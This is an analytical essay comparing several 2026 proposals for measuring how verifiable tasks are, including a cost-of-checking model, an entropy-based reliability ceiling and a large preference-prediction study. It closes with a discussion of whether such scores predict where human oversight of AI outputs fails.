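A sudoku puzzle easily meets the first four criteria, unlike a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that benefits most people.

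Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition mathematics answer trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for some programs.

How easy a task seems to verify also depends on what the judge knows to look for. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but a security specialist would also want to know whether the site exposes passwords, which takes much longer to check. The less skilled judge would therefore rate the task as easier to verify. Wei's criterion of "objective truth" has a similar weakness, because Wei defines it as agreement, and people can agree on something false, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether.

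Wei's essay has no procedure for turning the five properties into a score. Its main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied which jobs AI could learn through reinforcement learning. They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The model first decided whether each task required a physical body, and the 44% that did scored zero. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each rating.

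The model also received the occupation, because the same words can describe very different work. A statistical assistant who "prepares reports" formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer who does so weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested groups. The ratings in the last two columns are invented to show how the scale works.

| Dimension | A rating of 1 | A rating of 10 | Assistant | Officer |
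|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Needs rare experts, who disagree | A program can check it with certainty | 9 | 3 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and cheap to copy | 9 | 3 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit | All information is available digitally | 8 | 3 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 7 | 2 |
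| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | A single step | 8 | 4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and general | Immediate and specific | 8 | 3 |
| Tool access | Complex graphical software | Plain text or code | 8 | 7 |
| Output tangibility | Nothing to inspect | A self-contained product | 10 | 7 |

The index rescales the average rating so that it runs from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

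The assistant's ratings average 8.375, which gives an index of 82, and the officer's ratings average 4, which gives an index of 33. Among whole occupations, data entry keyers had the highest actual average index, at 76.

Two other AI models scored the same tasks, and the correlations between the three models' task scores were 0.87 to 0.90. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the models can agree and still be wrong, because AI models often share errors. The comparison with human ratings is indirect because it uses an earlier measure by Eloundou and colleagues, for which people judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.85. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the correlation was −0.10, so the agreement came mostly from physical work scoring low on both measures. This doesn't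 show that the AI models' scores are wrong, since a task that AI can speed up needn't be easy to train on, but it doesn't validate them either.

The index also measures something broader than verifiability. Dishwashers score zero, although anyone can see whether a plate is clean. And because all eight dimensions count equally, a task could get the lowest rating for verification and the highest for everything else and still score 87.5. In practice most of the ratings rise and fall together, so such a task would be unusual. Still, the verification rating by itself is more relevant to oversight than the full index. But that rating also mixes causes, since its lowest level combines a shortage of experts with disagreement among them. It isn't tied to a particular judge either, and the instructions allow for checking methods that might exist within five years, so a task could score well even if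 no current judge can check it.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assesses verifiability separately from difficulty. Its system writes test questions in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, along with data files and a recorded answer. AI agents then attempt each question several times. An AI judge assesses whether the question and data support a well-defined, gradable answer, and how often the agents got it right. The system revises any question that isn't both verifiable and hard.

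One question asks for the structural class of the crystal caesium lead bromide and gives the sizes of its ions and the rules for classifying it. Those rules make the answer, "distorted perovskite", easy to grade. Without them, two chemists might use different cut-offs and reach different answers that are both right.

A more capable agent would raise the success rate, but the verifiability rating should be unaffected, as a measure of the task should be. However, the rating comes from an AI judge that may be weak. The agents scored 22 to 26 percentage points lower on the system's biology and materials questions than on ones written by people. Faulty answer keys could explain some of that gap, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

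### The cost of a check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include the judge in their definition. In their model of an economy with capable AI agents, the cost of verifying a task is:

cost = w × t / S

Here t is the time until the true result becomes apparent, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. S is the judge's experience, and w is her wage, which rises with experience. The whole wait counts as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

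*Human measurability* is the share of tasks that cost less than some budget B to verify. The table applies this definition to five invented tasks and three invented judges. The judges are a novice who earns $30 an hour and has an experience level of 1, a specialist who earns $80 and has a level of 4, and a star who earns $400 and has a level of 8.

| Task | Hours until the result is clear | Novice | Specialist | Star |
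|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spreadsheet formula | 0.1 | $3 | $2 | $5 |
| Translate a letter | 3 | $90 | $60 | $150 |
| Analyse a survey | 4 | $120 | $80 | $200 |
| Design a database | 40 | $1,200 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Choose a start-up to fund | 40,000 | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |
| **Human measurability, budget $100** | | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| **Human measurability, budget $1,000** | | 60% | 80% | 60% |

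The measure ranges from 20% to 80% even though the tasks stay the same. With the specialist instead of the novice, a $100 budget covers checking one more task. With the star instead of the specialist, it covers two fewer, because the star works twice as fast but costs five times as much per hour. Catalini and colleagues call this pattern "verification cost disease".

They also define a *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be zero even when oversight is poor. Suppose that, of five tasks, agents can cheaply analyse surveys, design databases and choose start-ups, while the novice with $1,000 can check formulas, letters and surveys. Both shares are 60%, so the gap is zero, yet nobody can afford to check two of the three tasks the agents do. The model's *verifiable share* is a better measure for this purpose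 because it counts only tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check. In this example, only analysing surveys meets both conditions, so the verifiable share is 20%.

A sensible budget may also depend on the task's value. Spending $800,000 to check a $50 million investment may be reasonable, but $90 may be too much to spend checking a letter. Catalini and colleagues say that B can stand for the task's economic value, in which case each task should have its own budget.

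A more serious problem is that the formula includes the cost of a check but not the chance that the check is right. It also divides by experience for every task, as if practice always helped, even where Kahneman and Klein would expect no skill to develop. A veteran investor, for example, may approve a start-up faster than a beginner but be no better at choosing one. The cost is also infinite both for a question that depends on values, because no true result ever appears, and for a question whose answer nobody will ever discover. The measure can therefore show that a task is too costly to check, but not whether its answer is out of reach or indeterminate.

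### Uncertainty that no information removes

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses *entropy* to try to separate the parts of a task's uncertainty. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the person wants. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. The *reliability ceiling* is the fraction removed:

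R\* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

No model that sees only the prompt can exceed this ceiling, however large it is. Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts:

1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

The first part, δ_r, is uncertainty that somebody could remove by supplying missing information, such as a document or a test result. The second, δ_u, remains because the right output depends on something with no fixed value, such as taste.

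Suppose a newspaper article has eight equally likely headlines, or three bits of uncertainty. Reading the article rules out four, the newspaper's style guide rules out two more, and the choice between the last two is a matter of taste. Each step removes one bit. A model given only the article therefore has a ceiling of 1/3, and δ_r and δ_u are 1/3 each. Adding the style guide raises the ceiling to 2/3, which is the maximum.

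Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" if δ_r and δ_u are both zero, "ideally verifiable" if only δ_r is positive, and "unverifiable" if δ_u is positive. A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and output, and according to one of the paper's propositions, no such verifier can always be right on an unverifiable task. For example, if one editor would accept a headline and another would reject it, a verifier that sees only the article and the headline gives the same verdict for both editors, so it is wrong for one of them.

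An imperfect verifier doesn't prove that δ_u is positive, because a verifier without the style guide would make mistakes even if every editor had the same taste.

The proposition also depends on people differing in what they accept, but δ_u is calculated from what they would produce. Suppose two programmers indent their code differently but each accepts the other's style. If outputs that differ by even one character count as different, δ_u is positive, yet a verifier that accepts both styles is never wrong. Majumdar avoids this problem by treating programs that behave identically as the same output. It is much less clear which essays or research plans should count as the same.

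Majumdar warns that a prompt can determine the answer even when computing it is infeasible, so an item can be "fully verifiable" in Majumdar's sense even if no one can verify an answer in practice. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. Nothing is missing from the question, so δ_r and δ_u are both zero, but searching every line of play would take far more computing power than anyone has.

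In principle, δ_u is a property of the task, so changing the judge does not change it. This makes it the closest of these measures to a definition of indeterminacy. However, nobody can observe δ_u. Majumdar acknowledges this and leaves its estimation as an open problem. An estimate based on people's disagreements would rise whenever the judges were careless or uninformed, so a high estimate could still mean either weak judges or an unverifiable task.

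The line between the two parts can also move. Majumdar lists a user's style preferences as information somebody could supply, but treats aesthetic judgements as irreducible. If the newspaper's model could ask the editor on duty which headline she liked, her taste would count as missing information instead, and δ_u would shrink.

The paper's indirect evidence comes from benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores, a sign that progress has stalled. On most writing benchmarks the best score is well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks with exact checkers, scores have stalled only near the top. This fits the theory, but writing scores could also stall because the AI judges are weak or the reference answers are poor.

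### Checkable features, stated criteria and the remainder

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, have the most data. They collected 2.8 million texts along with records of how people had treated them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers upvoted a joke. They then defined 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and built three predictors for each:

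- One uses only features that a program can compute from the text.
- Another adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story has a rhythm that works when read aloud. An AI judge decides how far each text meets them.
- The full model also reads the text itself and learns directly from people's recorded choices.

They compared the predictors by AUC, the probability of ranking a preferred text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories on Reddit, programs and stated criteria together reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that people can put into words or code is therefore:

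(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

The other 43%, the remainder, is what the full model learned but the criteria did not capture. Some of what a model learns may have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day somebody posted a story. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features, corrected for them, and estimated the remainder for this task at 34% to 43%.

| What the predictors had to predict | Share captured by programs and stated criteria |
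|---|---|
| Editors' "best of" lists of fiction | All of it |
| Moderators' removal of jokes | 96% |
| Upvotes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for research papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 61% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Upvotes on short stories | 57% |

The share was generally 85% or more in code, mathematics, law and journalism. It was high for joke removals because moderators enforce published rules. Criteria such as a well-prepared surprise predicted upvotes on jokes fairly well, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

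Few of the program-computed features that Spangher and colleagues call "verifiable" actually verify anything. After two reviewers objected that computing something about a text isn't the same as verifying it, the team audited all 940 of these features. Only 17 carried out an executable check, meaning that they established a definite fact about the item, such as whether a program passed its tests. All 17 belonged to one task, predicting whether programmers would accept a proposed change to their code. Of the rest, 918 were surface statistics, such as length or readability, and five were metadata or scores from other models. One program meant to assess a story's plot measured the story's length, its number of paragraphs and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" became more frequent after the opening third.

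The researchers then wrote real checks wherever they could, but many of these applied to few items. For example, only 0.6% of press releases contained financial figures that a program could compare with the company's official filings. A program could compare the final answer with a key for 46% of solutions to competition mathematics problems, but this didn't improve the prediction. Spangher and colleagues now describe the "verifiable" share as a surface share in every field except code.

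Changing the judge could mean replacing the AI judge that applies the criteria or improving the criteria themselves. The researchers estimate that the best possible prompts would raise AUC by at most 0.05, and an ideal judge by at most 0.031. Even together, these gains wouldn't close the 0.127 gap for short stories, so a weak AI judge probably isn't the main cause of that gap. They could easily close smaller gaps, such as the 0.019 gap for joke removals. Better criteria might also reduce the remaining gap, since no specialist wrote criteria for the study.

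The other change is to the people whose choices the models predict. The remainder tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues think groups may share standards their members find hard to state, but they don't claim to have proved it.

A large remainder doesn't mean that nobody can judge the task. Research on food-safety inspectors found that they disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The inspectors seem to have been weak judges who could learn something that the code left out.

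A small remainder doesn't prove verifiability either, because the full model can learn only patterns in people's choices. If people chose at random, there would be nothing to learn and no remainder. A bias that everyone shared but nobody had put into words would appear in the remainder alongside any real skill. The researchers also used the scripts of 72 sketches from the television programme *Saturday Night Live* to try to predict which would be cut after rehearsal. Their predictions did no better than chance, presumably because the decision depended on the performance, which wasn't in the script.

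### Six measures of one task

These proposals treat the same task differently, for example deciding whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Only the 61% figure was measured; the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Proposal | Result for this task | With a better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wei's five properties | Lacks most of them, since reviews take hours and reviewers disagree | Checking may become faster and less noisy |
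| Eight-dimension scale | High for output tangibility, low for verification | No change, because the scale names no reviewer |
| *AutoSciBench* test | Fails, because there is no single gradeable answer | No change |
| Human measurability | Counts as measurable if the review costs less than the budget | Changes with the reviewer's wage and experience |
| δ_u | Positive if reviewers want different things from a paper; size unknown | No change in theory, but estimates would move |
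| Programs and stated criteria | Capture 61% of the predictable preference | Could change, because the decisions would change |

A developer could conclude from this table that people have the resources to check the task, that it has no correct answer, or that written criteria cover most of it. These conclusions are compatible because the measures assess different properties. But none of them explains why two reviewers disagreed about a particular paper.

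The wording of the task also strongly affects these measures. If the question were whether the averages in the paper's results match its data, a program could answer it in seconds, and nearly every measure would rate the task as easy. Kim and colleagues' system relies on this by revising a question until somebody can grade the answer. That is sensible for a test but risky for oversight, because the gradeable question may no longer be the one people needed answered.

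### Whether the scores predict failures of oversight

None of the six proposals measures how often specified judges with specified aids accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Human measurability includes only the cost of judging. *AutoSciBench* records how often agents solve a question, but a question can be hard to solve and easy to check. The preference study has millions of verdicts but no independent record of which were correct.

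None of these scores has been shown to predict where oversight will fail. The nearest evidence comes from Spangher and colleagues, who took groups of texts from which people had chosen a favourite, such as several answers to one question, and compared how often each predictor's top choice matched theirs. The full model did better than the stated criteria on 13 of 16 tasks, including by 17 percentage points for paper citations and 11 for acceptances. When the researchers randomly removed criteria to widen the gap between the two predictors, the criteria-based choices tended to get worse as the gap grew (a correlation of 0.65).

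Within a task, then, a larger remainder went with worse choices, but it was a poor guide to which tasks were riskier. On a mathematics forum, the remainder was smaller for predicting which answer the questioner accepted than for predicting votes. Yet relying on stated criteria led to a loss of 6.8 percentage points for accepted answers and only 1.4 for votes, probably because the competing answers were closer in quality. A "worse" choice here is one that people liked less, which may not be a mistake.

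A more direct test would be to score a varied set of tasks for verifiability in advance, plant known errors in some of the outputs, and count how many the judges miss. If the judges missed more errors on tasks with low scores, the scores would help decide where to add oversight. Repeating the test with more skilled judges would show how much of the failure was due to the first judges' lack of skill. The flawed experiment designs used by Ebadian and colleagues and the solutions in *FindTheFlaws* could supply some of the material, but only for tasks where experts can agree on what counts as an error.
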